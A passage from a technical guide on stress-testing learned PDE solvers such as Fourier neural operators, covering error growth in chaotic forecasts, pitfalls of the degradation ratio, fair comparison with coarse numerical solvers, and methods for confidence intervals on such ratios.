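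When errors grow slowly, long forecasts can be accurate. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) applies an FNO to equations that describe phenomena such as pulses in nerve cells. After 50 steps, the relative errors in the two variables were about 0.5% and 0.7%. The first error grew roughly linearly, as the formula allows when L = 1. The forecast followed the right cycle but slowly drifted out of phase with it. But the 50 steps covered only 0.5 time units, and the paper warns that the error could become a problem over longer periods.

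### When the forecast and the truth part ways

In a chaotic system, even an excellent network's forecast eventually diverges from the true solution, because nearby states separate at an average exponential rate λ, the leading Lyapunov exponent. *Small Models, Strong Priors* points out that a network that reproduces the dynamics over a time step Δt therefore needs an L of at least about e^(λΔt). If differences double every 10 steps, this minimum is about 1.07.

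The error can't grow forever, because the solution stays bounded. Once the forecast is unrelated to the truth, the two are like states picked at random. If both vary around zero with the same root mean square, the root mean square of their difference is √2 times as large, so the relative L2 error levels off at about 141%. A forecast of zero everywhere has an error of 100%, lower than that of a realistic forecast at this stage, so the usual error measure can no longer rank networks sensibly.

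The useful summary of the earlier stage is the time until divergence, or how long the error stays below a threshold fixed before the test. Duraisamy recommends expressing such times in the system's own units, such as Lyapunov times (1/λ). If the error doubles every 10 steps, one Lyapunov time is about 14 steps, so a 100-step forecast lasts about 7 Lyapunov times, or 10 doublings. By Duraisamy's figures, a 10-day weather forecast spans only 3 to 5 doublings of a small error.

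A network's rollout can diverge from the reference solution sooner than chaos alone would cause. In Duraisamy's tests on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, every network's errors grew faster than the Lyapunov exponent implies, typically by a factor of a few. A tester can check for this by running the reference solver twice, once from the correct state after one step and once from the network's prediction of that state. The gap between those runs shows how chaos alone amplifies the network's first error. If the network's own rollout diverges much sooner, most of the divergence comes from errors it makes at later steps.

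After a forecast diverges from the reference solution, a tester can still check whether the network produces the right kind of behaviour. The tester can compare the energy in each band of wavelengths and the long-run averages of quantities that matter to the user, such as the drag on a cylinder or the mean squared slope of the solution. Comparing the spread of values also helps, because a forecast can have the right average but miss the extremes. Finite runs never agree exactly, so the network's error is best judged against the difference between two long reference runs from different initial states. These comparisons would also reveal a network that damps the chaos, even if its response to a small perturbation looked reassuring.

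Matching the statistics doesn't show that a network can forecast, because it might produce typical states in the wrong order. That would be fine for estimating average drag but useless for predicting the flow at a particular time. Duraisamy argues that researchers often confuse the two abilities in papers, and testers should report which one they measured.

*Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) shows how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. It tests a generative network called MeLISA on a simulated turbulent flow. Ordinary neural operators had lower errors over the first few steps but quickly lost fine detail, while MeLISA's spectral error soon levelled off. One FNO variant couldn't complete the 320 frames of an ordinary test trajectory. MeLISA remained stable for 9,998 frames, and its output still looked plausible. A network stuck on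 a single realistic frame would also be stable and look plausible, so a run of that length still needs the statistical comparisons.

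## The degradation ratio and what it hides

Testers often summarise a stress test with the degradation ratio. If b is the baseline error and s is the error under stress (the stressed error), then

D = s / b

A network whose error rises from 2% on ordinary test cases to 6% at lower viscosity has D = 3.

The ratio has no units, so it puts errors in temperature, pressure and option prices on one scale. It also measures each network against its own baseline. Shikhman, who trained 750 networks on five equations, uses it to measure robustness "relative to baseline accuracy rather than in absolute terms". That suits a study of how a stressor affects a network, but it can mislead someone choosing between two networks.

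### Versions of the ratio

A stressor usually has several severity levels, and papers combine the errors at these levels differently. Shikhman divides the worst error at any level by the baseline error. Adding a more severe level can raise this version of D but never lower it, so scores from tests with different ranges aren't comparable. Other testers average the error over the levels, so adding mild levels usually lowers the score.

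*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysBiasBench, which combines five levels of initial-state complexity with five levels of how much the solution changes between steps. Training covers three of the 25 combinations. The paper's version of D, ShiftDamage, divides the error for one combination by the average error over those three.

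The mean of such ratios over several equations can be much larger than the growth in average error. When the change between steps went beyond the training range, the mean ShiftDamage was 4.8, but the median was only 1.9, and the average error also rose by a factor of 1.9, from 0.225 to 0.428. A few very small baseline errors can produce this kind of gap. For example, if a network's error goes from 0.5% to 5% on one equation and from 40% to 44% on another, the mean of the two ratios is 5.6, but the average error grows by a factor of only 1.2.

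For rollouts, Chu and colleagues divide the error over a long forecast by the error in its first step. This ratio depends heavily on the forecast's length. For one family of networks, MORPH, the average ratio was 9.1 over the ten steps used in training and 22.8 over the five steps after that.

### A better network with a worse ratio

Suppose network A's error goes from 1% to 8% under stress, and network B's goes from 10% to 12%. A has D = 8 and B has D = 1.2, so B looks far more robust. But A is still the more accurate of the two under stress. In general, A has the lower stressed error whenever

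D_A / D_B < b_B / b_A

Here the left side is 6.7 and the right side is 10. A reader who sees only the two values of D can't check this condition.

Improving a network can also raise its ratio. If further training cuts B's baseline error to 5% and leaves its stressed error at 12%, D doubles to 2.4, although neither error has increased. D rises even when both errors fall, if the baseline error falls by a larger proportion. For example, when Chu and colleagues used more complex training data, average errors fell under every kind of shift, but ShiftDamage rose.

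The factor by which a stressor multiplies a network's error often depends on the network's baseline error, and then D doesn't compare networks fairly. Suppose a stressor adds a new error of 6% to every network, perhaps because none of them receives the changed viscosity. If the new error is unrelated to the baseline error, their squares add, and s = √(b² + 0.06²).

| Baseline error | Stressed error | D |
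|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1% | 6.1 |
| 5% | 7.8% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 20.9% | 1.04 |

The stressor does the same thing to all four networks, yet D makes the least accurate one look almost immune.

### A correlation that comes from dividing

A tester with results for many networks might plot D against b to see whether accurate networks are less robust. The plot will often slope downwards, but some or all of the slope may come from dividing by b.

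The statistician Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* (2024) retells his example, in which a biologist divides the lengths of two leg bones by the length of an arm bone from the same skeleton and finds that the two ratios are strongly correlated. The ratios would be correlated even if someone had shuffled the bones between skeletons, because both have the same divisor.

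Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, applies Pearson's formula to a ratio and its own divisor. Logarithms give the result quickly, since log D = log s − log b. Suppose log s and log b are unrelated and both have variance σ². The covariance of log D with log b is then −σ², and the variance of log D is 2σ², so their correlation is

−σ² / √(2σ² · σ²) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

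When log s and log b have equal variances, the log degradation ratio, log(s/b), has a strong negative correlation with log b even if the baseline error b does not predict the stressed error s. If log s and log b have correlation r, the expected correlation between log(s/b) and log b is −√((1 − r)/2), which is −0.5 for r = 0.5 and −0.22 for r = 0.9.

Tu recommends comparing an observed correlation with this value instead of with zero, and shows that doing so can reverse a conclusion. In data on 47 gum lesions, the correlation between initial depth and percentage reduction after surgery was 0.35. (The sign is positive because a percentage reduction is 1 minus the ratio.) The formula gives 0.63 when initial depth has no effect on the percentage, so a correlation of 0.35 suggests that deeper lesions improved by a smaller percentage, whereas comparing it with zero would suggest a larger one.

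For learned solvers, it's simpler to avoid the degradation ratio D = s/b and plot the log of the stressed error s against the log of the baseline error b. A slope of 1 means that D is about the same for accurate and inaccurate networks. A slope of 0 means that the stressed error doesn't depend on the baseline error. The same data would have a slope of −1 on a plot of log D against log b. Chance errors in b still matter, because an unusually easy set of baseline cases makes b too low and D too high.

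### Ratios below 1, saturation and vanishing solutions

A ratio below 1 means the error fell under stress. Shikhman's lowest average is 0.705, for DeepONet on long forecasts of the nonlinear Schrödinger equation. The 95% interval runs from 0.675 to 0.735, so chance differences between the 50 training runs don't explain the drop.

D can fall below 1 even when a network is no more robust. The stressed cases may be easier, as in Xie and Luo's test with a changed wave speed, where the FNO had D = 0.3. The baseline may also be a mixture. ShiftDamage compares a very simple initial state with an average over simple, medium and complex ones, so a value below 1 may reflect only the simplicity of that state. The forecast may also decay to zero under stress. If the baseline forecast is a realistic state unrelated to the truth (an error of about 141%) and the stressed forecast is zero everywhere (100%),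 D is 0.71, but the network is useless in both cases.

Those two error levels also limit how far D can rise. A network with a baseline error of 50% usually can't go much above D = 2 or 3 unless its output blows up, while one with a baseline error of 1% can reach D = 100. In Shikhman's test with new edge temperatures on a plate, the FNO that didn't receive the edge values had an error of about 100% both at baseline and under stress, so D = 1.00. The FNO that received them had D = 6.3, although its stressed error was about half as large.

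Relative error causes a different problem when the true solution is close to zero. In the rod with ν = 0.2, a wave with k = 1 has shrunk to a height of 0.368 by t = 5, and a wave with k = 2 to 0.018. If a network gets both heights wrong by 0.01, its relative errors are 2.7% and 55%. Treating k = 2 as the stressor gives D = 20, although the absolute error is the same for both waves.

Chu and colleagues calculate relative error separately for every sample and time step before averaging, so that high-energy solutions don't dominate the average. But solutions that have nearly vanished can then dominate it. One remedy is to divide both b and s by a fixed scale, such as the root mean square of the true solutions in the baseline cases. Dividing by each field's own spread, as The Well does, doesn't solve the problem, because the spread also shrinks as the rod cools.

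### Other ways to express the loss

The alternatives are easiest to compare on full curves of error against severity. Let s(q) be the error at severity q, so that s(0) = b. The table below extends the example of A and B and adds a conventional numerical solver, with error c(q), on a grid coarse enough to run in the same time as the networks.

| Severity q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
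| Network B | 10% | 10.5% | 11% | 12% |
| Coarse numerical solver | 5% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 6% |

The next table gives each measure at severity 3, except the area and the tolerance limit, which use the whole curve. The tolerance τ is 5%.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation ratio | s/b | By what factor did the error grow? | 8 | 1.2 |
| Stressed error | s | How large is the error in these conditions? | 8% | 12% |
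| Difference | s − b | How much error did the stressor add? | 7 points | 2 points |
| Log ratio | ln(s/b) | What was the growth, on a scale where doubling and halving cancel? | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| Area under the curve, divided by the range Q | (1/Q) ∫₀^Q s(q) dq | What is the average error if all severities up to Q are equally common? | 3.5% | 10.8% |
| Tolerance limit | lowest q at which s(q) exceeds τ | How far can conditions change before the error is too large? | 2.25 | 0 |
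| Ratio to coarse solver | s/c | Would a conventional solver do better in the same time? | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The stressed error is the right number for choosing between networks when the conditions are known. The difference doesn't become huge when b is tiny, but like D it favours B here. The log ratio is better than D for averaging but has all of D's other problems. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 have a mean of 1.25, which suggests a loss, while their logarithms average to zero.

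The area depends on the severity scale, so using the logarithm of viscosity instead of viscosity changes it. An operator who knows how often each severity occurs can weight the curve by those frequencies to get the expected error in use. The tolerance limit is easy to act on because it is a value of the stressor itself, such as the lowest viscosity at which the network is accurate enough. It doesn't measure how large the error gets beyond that point, and if the error never crosses the tolerance, the tester can report only that the limit lies outside the tested range.

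D is still useful for comparing stressors on a single network, because the divisor stays the same and D ranks the stressors exactly as the stressed error does. D can also give an early warning. A's error doubles with each level, and if that continued, it would reach 16% at level 4 and probably exceed B's.

### Comparing with a coarse numerical solver

The comparison with a conventional solver matters because speed is the main reason for using a learned one. Researchers have often made this comparison badly, even on ordinary test cases. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method on a fluid-related PDE. They judged that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning a numerical method that performs worse than it should.

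McGreivy and Hakim give two rules for a fair comparison between learned and numerical solvers. The two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a numerical solver can run much faster on a coarser grid, and the numerical method must be efficient for that equation. They redid ten published comparisons using stronger numerical methods, and the numerical method beat the learned one in seven. The FNO's speed-up on the Navier–Stokes equations fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times, with the network running on a GPU and the numerical solver on a laptop CPU. On a one-dimensional transport equation, DeepONet went from 24 times faster than the numerical method to 10 times slower.

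The 79% figure depends partly on judgement. McGreivy and Hakim contacted the papers' authors, received 15 replies about 23 papers, and changed six entries in their review as a result. In six of the replies, the respondents disagreed with the review. The review also leaves out Darcy flow and weather, and it stops in April 2023.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, have since measured the costs for Darcy flow. They matched each FNO with the coarsest numerical solution that was at least as accurate, and calculated how many problems the network must solve before it saves time overall:

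N* = (time to generate data + time to train) / (time per numerical solution − time per prediction)

With 1,000 training examples, N* was about 31,000 on a 64 × 64 grid and about 920,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The FNO's error depended mostly on the number of training examples, so a finer grid made the network slower without making it much more accurate, and a coarse numerical solution could still match it. With 500 examples or fewer on the finest grid, the network never saved time, because a prediction took 9.5 milliseconds and the matching numerical solution 8.9. Huang and colleagues used an untuned FNO on a graphics processor and ran the numerical solver on one ordinary processor core, so other set-ups would give different figures.

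These comparisons used ordinary test cases. Under stress, the network's error grows, so an even coarser numerical solution can match it. Many numerical methods have an error proportional to the square of the grid spacing. For these methods, if D = 4, the matching solver can double its spacing. In a two-dimensional flow, it then needs a quarter as many grid points and typically half as many time steps, which is about an eighth of the work. A network that was 7 times faster at equal accuracy would now be slightly slower. The stressor may also increase the coarse solver's error, for example by creating detail too fine for its grid, so a tester should run the solver on the stressed cases instead of relying on this estimate.

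The version in the table above fixes the running time instead. The tester coarsens the grid until the numerical solver runs as fast as the network, then compares their errors at every severity. Both should receive the same information, so if the network's input doesn't include the changed viscosity, the numerical solver should use the old value. If the numerical solver is slower than the network even on the coarsest usable grid, the tester can report the numerical solver's time and error separately.

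If the stressor triples the coarse solver's error as well as the network's, the shifted problems are probably harder to solve, and unfamiliarity may not be the main reason the network loses accuracy.

### Choosing the error first

All of these measures depend on which error is used. Even squaring matters, because the ratio of two mean squared errors is the square of the ratio of the corresponding root mean squared errors. Huang and colleagues tested a network for steady heat conduction and found that its error rose about 16-fold when the boundary values varied four times as much. They count this as a failure, but the rise may reflect little or no loss of relative accuracy. The problem is linear, so the solution also varies four times as much. A network that stayed equally accurate in relative terms would therefore have four times the absolute error and 16 times the mean squared error, which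 is the measure they use elsewhere for this network.

An average over the whole field can also hide a serious local error. A 64 × 64 grid has 252 of its 4,096 points on the edge. Suppose the error is 2% overall and 1% on the edge, both as a share of the typical temperature. If a stressor raises the edge error to 10% and leaves the interior unchanged, the overall error rises to 3.2%, so D is 1.6 for the whole plate and 10 for its edge. The edge error is the relevant measure for someone who needs the heat loss through the edge.

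Takamoto and colleagues found the overall root mean square error a poor guide, especially for turbulent flows and solutions with sharp jumps. PDEBench therefore also reports the error in conserved quantities, the largest error at any point, and the error in low, middle and high frequency bands. The error in a conserved quantity such as total mass can be almost zero in the baseline cases, which makes the degradation ratio meaningless, so it's better to report the amount of mass gained or lost.

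For a shock wave, the important error may be its position. If a solver misplaces a jump of fixed height by a distance δ, the squared error is proportional to δ, so the L2 error is proportional to √δ. A stressor that quadruples the position error therefore only doubles the L2 error.

*Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) recommends choosing quantities that suit the intended application and comparing methods at a fixed physical accuracy. For a metal-forming engineer, the quantity might be the stress along one line. In SIMSHIFT, predictions of that stress got worse while the average error improved. Testers should choose the quantity before the test, because someone who tries several error measures afterwards can usually find one that makes a network look robust.

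### The numbers to report

A short report should state the error tolerance and give the baseline error and the stressed error at every severity, using the error measure that matters for the application. It should also give the error of a numerical solver with the same running time on the same cases, and the typical size of the true solution at each severity, since relative error can grow simply because the solution has shrunk. For A and B, this adds one row to the table of curves.

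Readers can calculate D and most of the other measures from those numbers, but they can't recover the errors from D alone. Shikhman tabulates the ratios to three decimal places but shows the baseline errors only in a chart, so readers can estimate the stressed errors only roughly. Each error also needs an interval, because it comes from a limited number of test cases and training runs.

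## Confidence intervals on degradation

A degradation ratio D measured on a few networks and a few dozen test cases would change if the tester repeated the experiment. A 95% confidence interval indicates by how much. Strictly speaking, it is computed by a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a learned solver, "the true value" can mean several quantities, so the tester has to choose one first.

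### What the interval describes

A researcher studying whether FNOs stay accurate at low viscosity needs the average degradation over all the networks that one training procedure could produce, whereas an engineer about to use a single trained FNO needs only the degradation of that network. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) also distinguish between a training procedure and a model it produces in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained 25 copies of the language model BERT from different seeds so that other researchers could study the procedure.

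A similar choice is whether to report a solver's error on the test problems alone or to estimate its error on similar problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It reports that two language models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Most learned solvers give the same answer every time they are run on the same problem, so their average error on 64 particular problems has no sampling uncertainty. That average is uncertain only as an estimate of the error on other problems.

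### Sources of variation

The seed, the training data and the test cases all affect the result, and an interval covers only the ones that the tester varied.

| Design | Variation covered | Variation left out |
|---|---|---|
| One network, resampled test cases | Test cases | Seed, training data |
| Several seeds, same training and test data | Seed | Training data, test cases |
| Several seeds, new training data for each, same test cases | Seed, training data | Test cases |
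| The same, with resampled test cases | All three | None of the three |

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) suggests measuring the effect of training data by retraining on resampled versions of one dataset. With a PDE, the tester can instead run the reference solver on new inputs to generate independent training sets, though this takes more compute.

Papers don't always make clear which design they used. *Forcing and Diagnosing Failure Modes of Fourier Neural Operators* (2026), an earlier version of Shikhman's stress tests, says in one place that its seeds change the starting weights and data order, and in another that they change the data too. A conference checklist reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) calls for authors to state which factors their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation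 or a standard error. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) does this well. It compares training settings over four seeds and states that its intervals leave out uncertainty from its 31 test photographs and from how it split the data.

The choice of severity settings is another source of variation that needs separate treatment. A confidence interval computed at a viscosity of 0.001 does not apply to 0.0005, however many networks were used to compute it. But if the tester draws a viscosity for each test case at random from an operator's records, resampling the cases also accounts for variation in severity.

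Error in the reference solver also makes D uncertain, and testing more networks or more cases doesn't reduce it. It's better to report this uncertainty as a range. Suppose the measured error is 1% at baseline and 3% under stress, so the ratio D is 3, and the reference solutions could be off by up to 0.2% at baseline and 0.5% under stress. The true error is then between 0.8% and 1.2% at baseline and between 2.5% and 3.5% under stress, so D could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.4. A tester can estimate the reference error by solving a few cases again on a finer grid.

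Another common mistake is to treat many observations from one run as independent, which Krishnamachari (2026) warns against in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. If a test set has 50 simulated trajectories of ten frames each, and the errors in any two frames of a trajectory have a correlation of 0.8, the 500 frames are equivalent to 500/(1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 61 independent ones. An interval based on 500 is then nearly three times too narrow. In PhysBiasBench, Chu and colleagues avoid this problem by resampling whole trajectories.

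### Reproducing a published interval

When Shikhman tested 50 FNOs for the Poisson equation on a finer grid, D averaged 18.417 with a standard deviation of 5.572. The standard error, which measures how much the average itself would vary between repeated experiments, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of networks. The usual 95% interval is

18.417 ± 1.96 × 5.572/√50 = 18.417 ± 1.544

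or 16.87 to 19.96, which matches the published interval. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation, gives 2.01 for 50 networks and an interval of 16.83 to 20.00, so the choice hardly matters here. With five networks the factor would be 2.78.

This interval is about the average. It doesn't tell a user what to expect from one network, which can be very different.

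| Network and stressor | Mean D | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean | Estimated range for 95% of single networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO, Poisson, finer grid | 18.417 | 5.572 | 16.87–19.96 | 9.9–31.5 |
| CNO, Black–Scholes, new payoff type | 12.239 | 7.805 | 10.08–14.40 | 3.3–32.4 |
| DeepONet, Black–Scholes, new payoff type | 2.338 | 2.005 | 1.78–2.89 | 0.4–7.6 |

The last column assumes that log D is normally distributed. This is a guess, because the published table gives no individual values. Assuming that D itself is normal is clearly worse. For the CNO, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations runs from −3.1 to 27.5, and an error ratio can't be negative. The conference checklist warns against symmetric error bars of this kind.

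For the DeepONet, the standard deviation of D is almost as large as the mean, so D is far more likely to be skewed, with many modest values and a few very large ones, than symmetric. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 12% of networks, or about six of the 50, below zero, but D must be positive. Any symmetric distribution of positive numbers with this mean must lie between 0 and 4.68, and it would need most of its values near the two ends to have a standard deviation of 2.0. Under the log-normal assumption, the median is 1.77, just below the lower end of the interval for the mean, and one network in twenty has a D above 6.

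### What the largest of 50 values shows

A tester can put a limit on bad outcomes without assuming any particular distribution. Let q be the 94th percentile of D, the value that 94% of all networks from this training procedure stay below. The chance that 50 independent networks all fall below q is

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

With a little over 95% confidence, the largest of the 50 values is at least as high as the 94th percentile, so no more than about 6% of future networks should do worse than the worst one observed.

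| Networks trained | Percentile that the largest value bounds, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 54th |
| 10 | 74th |
| 50 | 94th |
| 59 | 95th |
| 299 | 99th |

Testing five networks reveals very little about rare failures, since nearly half of all future networks could be worse than the worst of the five. The method requires only the maximum, so papers should report it, but Shikhman's table gives only means, standard deviations and intervals.

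The limit also works when a rollout blows up and D is infinite, but one such run makes the mean meaningless. Krishnamachari advises testers to write down their exclusion rules before starting and to report how many runs they excluded. For a solver, the share of networks that blow up is often the most important result.

### Four methods on one small dataset

Suppose a tester runs one network on eight initial states, first at the usual viscosity and then at a lower one.

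| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error (%) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Stressed error (%) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 15 | 7.5 |

The ratio of the two means is D = 3. For eight cases, Student's t factor is 2.365.

The **log-ratio method** takes ln(stressed error/baseline error) for each case. The eight logarithms have a mean of 1.104 and a standard deviation of 0.195, so their interval is 1.104 ± 2.365 × 0.195/√8. Taking exponentials gives an estimate of 3.01 and an interval of 2.56 to 3.55. This interval can never include negative values. But the method estimates the typical growth factor of a single case (the geometric mean), not the growth in average error, and it gives a case with a tiny baseline error as much weight as any other.

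**The delta method.** This method treats the ratio as a straight line near the observed means, which gives

(standard error of D / D)² ≈ v_b/b² + v_s/s² − 2c/(bs)

The mean errors are b and s, their squared standard errors are v_b and v_s, and the covariance of the two means is c. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard at baseline are also hard under stress. For the eight cases, the right-hand side is 0.0257 + 0.0286 − 0.0505 = 0.0038. The standard error of D is 3 × √0.0038 ≈ 0.185, and the interval is 2.56 to 3.44.

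Leaving out the covariance would give an interval of 1.35 to 4.65, almost four times as wide. That wide interval would be correct if the tester had used different initial states for the baseline and the stress test. Matching the narrow interval with separate states would take about 14 times as many cases, so reusing the same states is more efficient wherever the stressor allows it. Chu and colleagues shift the time scale by sampling the same simulated trajectories at shorter or longer intervals, which gives closely matched cases.

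**Fieller's method.** If the true ratio is ρ, then (stressed error − ρ × baseline error) averages zero over all possible cases. Fieller's method applies an ordinary t-test to that difference for every value of ρ and keeps the values the test doesn't reject. For ρ = 3.5, the eight differences average −1.25 with a standard error of 0.513. The mean is 2.44 standard errors below zero, which exceeds the test's critical value of 2.365, so 3.5 lies outside the interval, which runs from 2.54 to 3.48.

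Fieller's interval sometimes has no upper limit. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) shows that this happens whenever the baseline mean isn't significantly different from zero, because the data then allow a denominator arbitrarily close to zero. One extreme case can cause this even though errors are positive. If seven baseline errors are 0.1% and the eighth is 5%, the mean is 0.71% with a standard error of 0.61%, so it is only 1.2 standard errors above zero and the interval is unbounded. The test's normal assumption is poor for such data, but the unbounded interval is still a useful warning that eight cases like these barely determine the baseline.

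Franz cites a proof that if the denominator can be close to zero, the true confidence level of any method that always returns a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far below the stated one. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) points out that the delta method approaches its stated level only as the sample grows. As a rule of thumb, Franz accepts the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap when the standard error of the baseline mean is less than a third of that mean. In the example, the standard error is 16% of the mean.

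**The paired bootstrap.** The bootstrap imitates repeated experiments by resampling the data:

1. Draw eight cases at random from the eight, with replacement, and keep each baseline error with its stressed error.
2. Divide the mean stressed error by the mean baseline error.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

One draw might be cases 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 8, which give D = 69/22.5 = 3.07. The interval from all the draws is about 2.68 to 3.37. Chu and colleagues use a paired bootstrap over 50 test trajectories. Their 60,000 measurements don't include repeated training runs, so their intervals apply only to the networks they trained.

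| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Log ratios | 2.56–3.55 |
| Delta method, with covariance | 2.56–3.44 |
| Fieller | 2.54–3.48 |
| Paired bootstrap | 2.68–3.37 |

The bootstrap interval is the narrowest, probably because, unlike the other three, it makes no allowance for estimating the spread from only eight cases, rather than because it is more precise. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap as the default but calls its percentile intervals optimistic below about eight observations, and Franz found slightly low coverage below 15. For eight cases, Fieller's interval is the safer choice. The normal approximation also needs more data than many testers assume. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, though most of those tests score answers as right or wrong rather than measuring a continuous error.

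### Resampling networks and test cases together

When a study has several networks and one shared set of test cases, its average depends on both. Suppose log D varies between networks with standard deviation σ_n and between test cases with standard deviation σ_c. If every one of the M networks runs on the same N cases, then

variance of the average ≈ σ_n²/M + σ_c²/N

plus a smaller term, because some networks do unusually well or badly on particular cases. With σ_n = 0.3, σ_c = 0.5, M = 50 and N = 64, the two parts have standard errors of 0.042 and 0.063, which combine to 0.075. An interval based only on the differences between networks would be little more than half as wide as it should be, and training more networks wouldn't help, because the second term doesn't depend on M.

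Sellam and colleagues handle this with a two-level bootstrap. In each repetition, the tester draws M networks and, separately, N cases, both with replacement, then calculates the average using the same drawn cases for every drawn network. For a degradation ratio, each case should again keep its baseline and stressed errors together.

This mattered in their own comparison of two ways of training BERT to reduce gender bias, which used 25 networks for each and a test covering 60 occupations. They reported p-values, which are small when chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the networks, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The evidence for a difference was therefore much weaker when they resampled both than when they resampled only the networks.

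*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* suggests a variant in which the tester bootstraps the test cases separately for each seed and pools all the results. This doesn't average over the networks, so the interval doesn't shrink as their number grows. It describes roughly what one newly trained network would score on a test of this size. That may well be what a user wants, but it's the wrong interval for an average over networks.

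If each network is tested on its own set of cases, as Shikhman's may have been, the spread between networks already includes the variation between cases. The simple interval for the mean is then correct, but the standard deviation overstates how much the networks themselves differ.

### Biases that more networks don't remove

Random errors in the measured baseline make the average ratio of stressed to baseline error too high, because underestimating the denominator raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose the true baseline error is 1%, the stressed error is always 2%, and a small test set measures the baseline as either 0.5% or 1.5% with equal probability. The measured ratios are 4 and 1.33, with a mean of 2.67. Dividing the mean stressed error by the mean baseline error gives the true ratio of 2.

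If the baseline noise has a standard deviation of c times the baseline and is unrelated to the noise in the stressed error, the mean ratio is too high by a factor of about 1 + c². The excess is 1% for c = 0.1 and 9% for c = 0.3. With Shikhman's 64 baseline cases per network, c is 1/8 if the standard deviation of single-case errors equals their mean. The bias is then under 2%, which is negligible next to a D of 18. Averaging ratios from single test cases makes the bias serious. In Franz's simulations, intervals built that way became less reliable when the sample grew from 20 to 500, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

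This bias comes from measurement noise. If the networks' true baselines differ, the mean of their ratios also differs from the ratio of their mean errors, but then both numbers are correct measures of different quantities.

Reporting the worst D from several severity settings causes a larger bias. Suppose a stressor has no effect, so the true D is 1 at all five settings, and each measured value has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the five values averages 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported D averages 1.12. With 20 settings, it would average 1.19.

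Averaging over networks doesn't remove this bias, because every network's D has it. Fifty networks would typically give an interval of about 1.10 to 1.13, which excludes 1 although nothing has changed. Shikhman's D uses the worst setting, so the averages of 1.02 to 1.06 for several stressors on the Navier–Stokes equations could come from noise alone. The bias is smaller if all the settings share the same test cases, because their errors then tend to rise and fall together. If the errors at different settings have a correlation of 0.75, the average D falls from 1.12 to 1.06.

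A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the worst setting on half of the cases and measuring D at that setting on the other half. This may slightly understate the true maximum if noise led to the wrong choice, but it won't create degradation where there is none. The tester can also draw five more baseline test sets and check how far above 1 their worst ratio lies.

### Comparing two designs

Many readers compare two designs by checking whether their intervals overlap. That can mislead, as the volatility test on the Black–Scholes equation shows. D averaged 1.272 for DeepONet, with an interval of 1.239 to 1.304, and 1.357 for the CNO, with an interval of 1.301 to 1.413. The intervals overlap slightly. But the difference is 0.085, and its standard error is

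√((0.118² + 0.203²)/50) ≈ 0.033

where 0.118 and 0.203 are the two standard deviations. The interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.15, which excludes zero. Krishnamachari recommends reporting this interval instead of two separate ones.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise. If both designs train on the same datasets and run on the same test cases, the tester can subtract their results pair by pair, which removes the difficulty they share. Giving both designs the same seed helps much less, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes. But a network and a modified copy of it do form a true pair. Sellam and colleagues therefore draw matching networks for both designs in that case and draw them separately otherwise, using the same test cases for both designs either way.

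The Black–Scholes difference has a p-value of about 0.01, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But it is one of 54 such comparisons a reader could make from Shikhman's table, which has 18 combinations of equation and stressor and three designs. If no real differences existed, we would still expect two or three of the 54 p-values to fall below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/54 ≈ 0.0009, and the Black–Scholes difference does not pass this stricter threshold.

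Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest that is at most 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and counts it and all those before it as findings. This procedure suits a broad survey of stressors. A tester who cares about one stressor in particular can name it before the test and leave its p-value uncorrected.

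### How many networks to train

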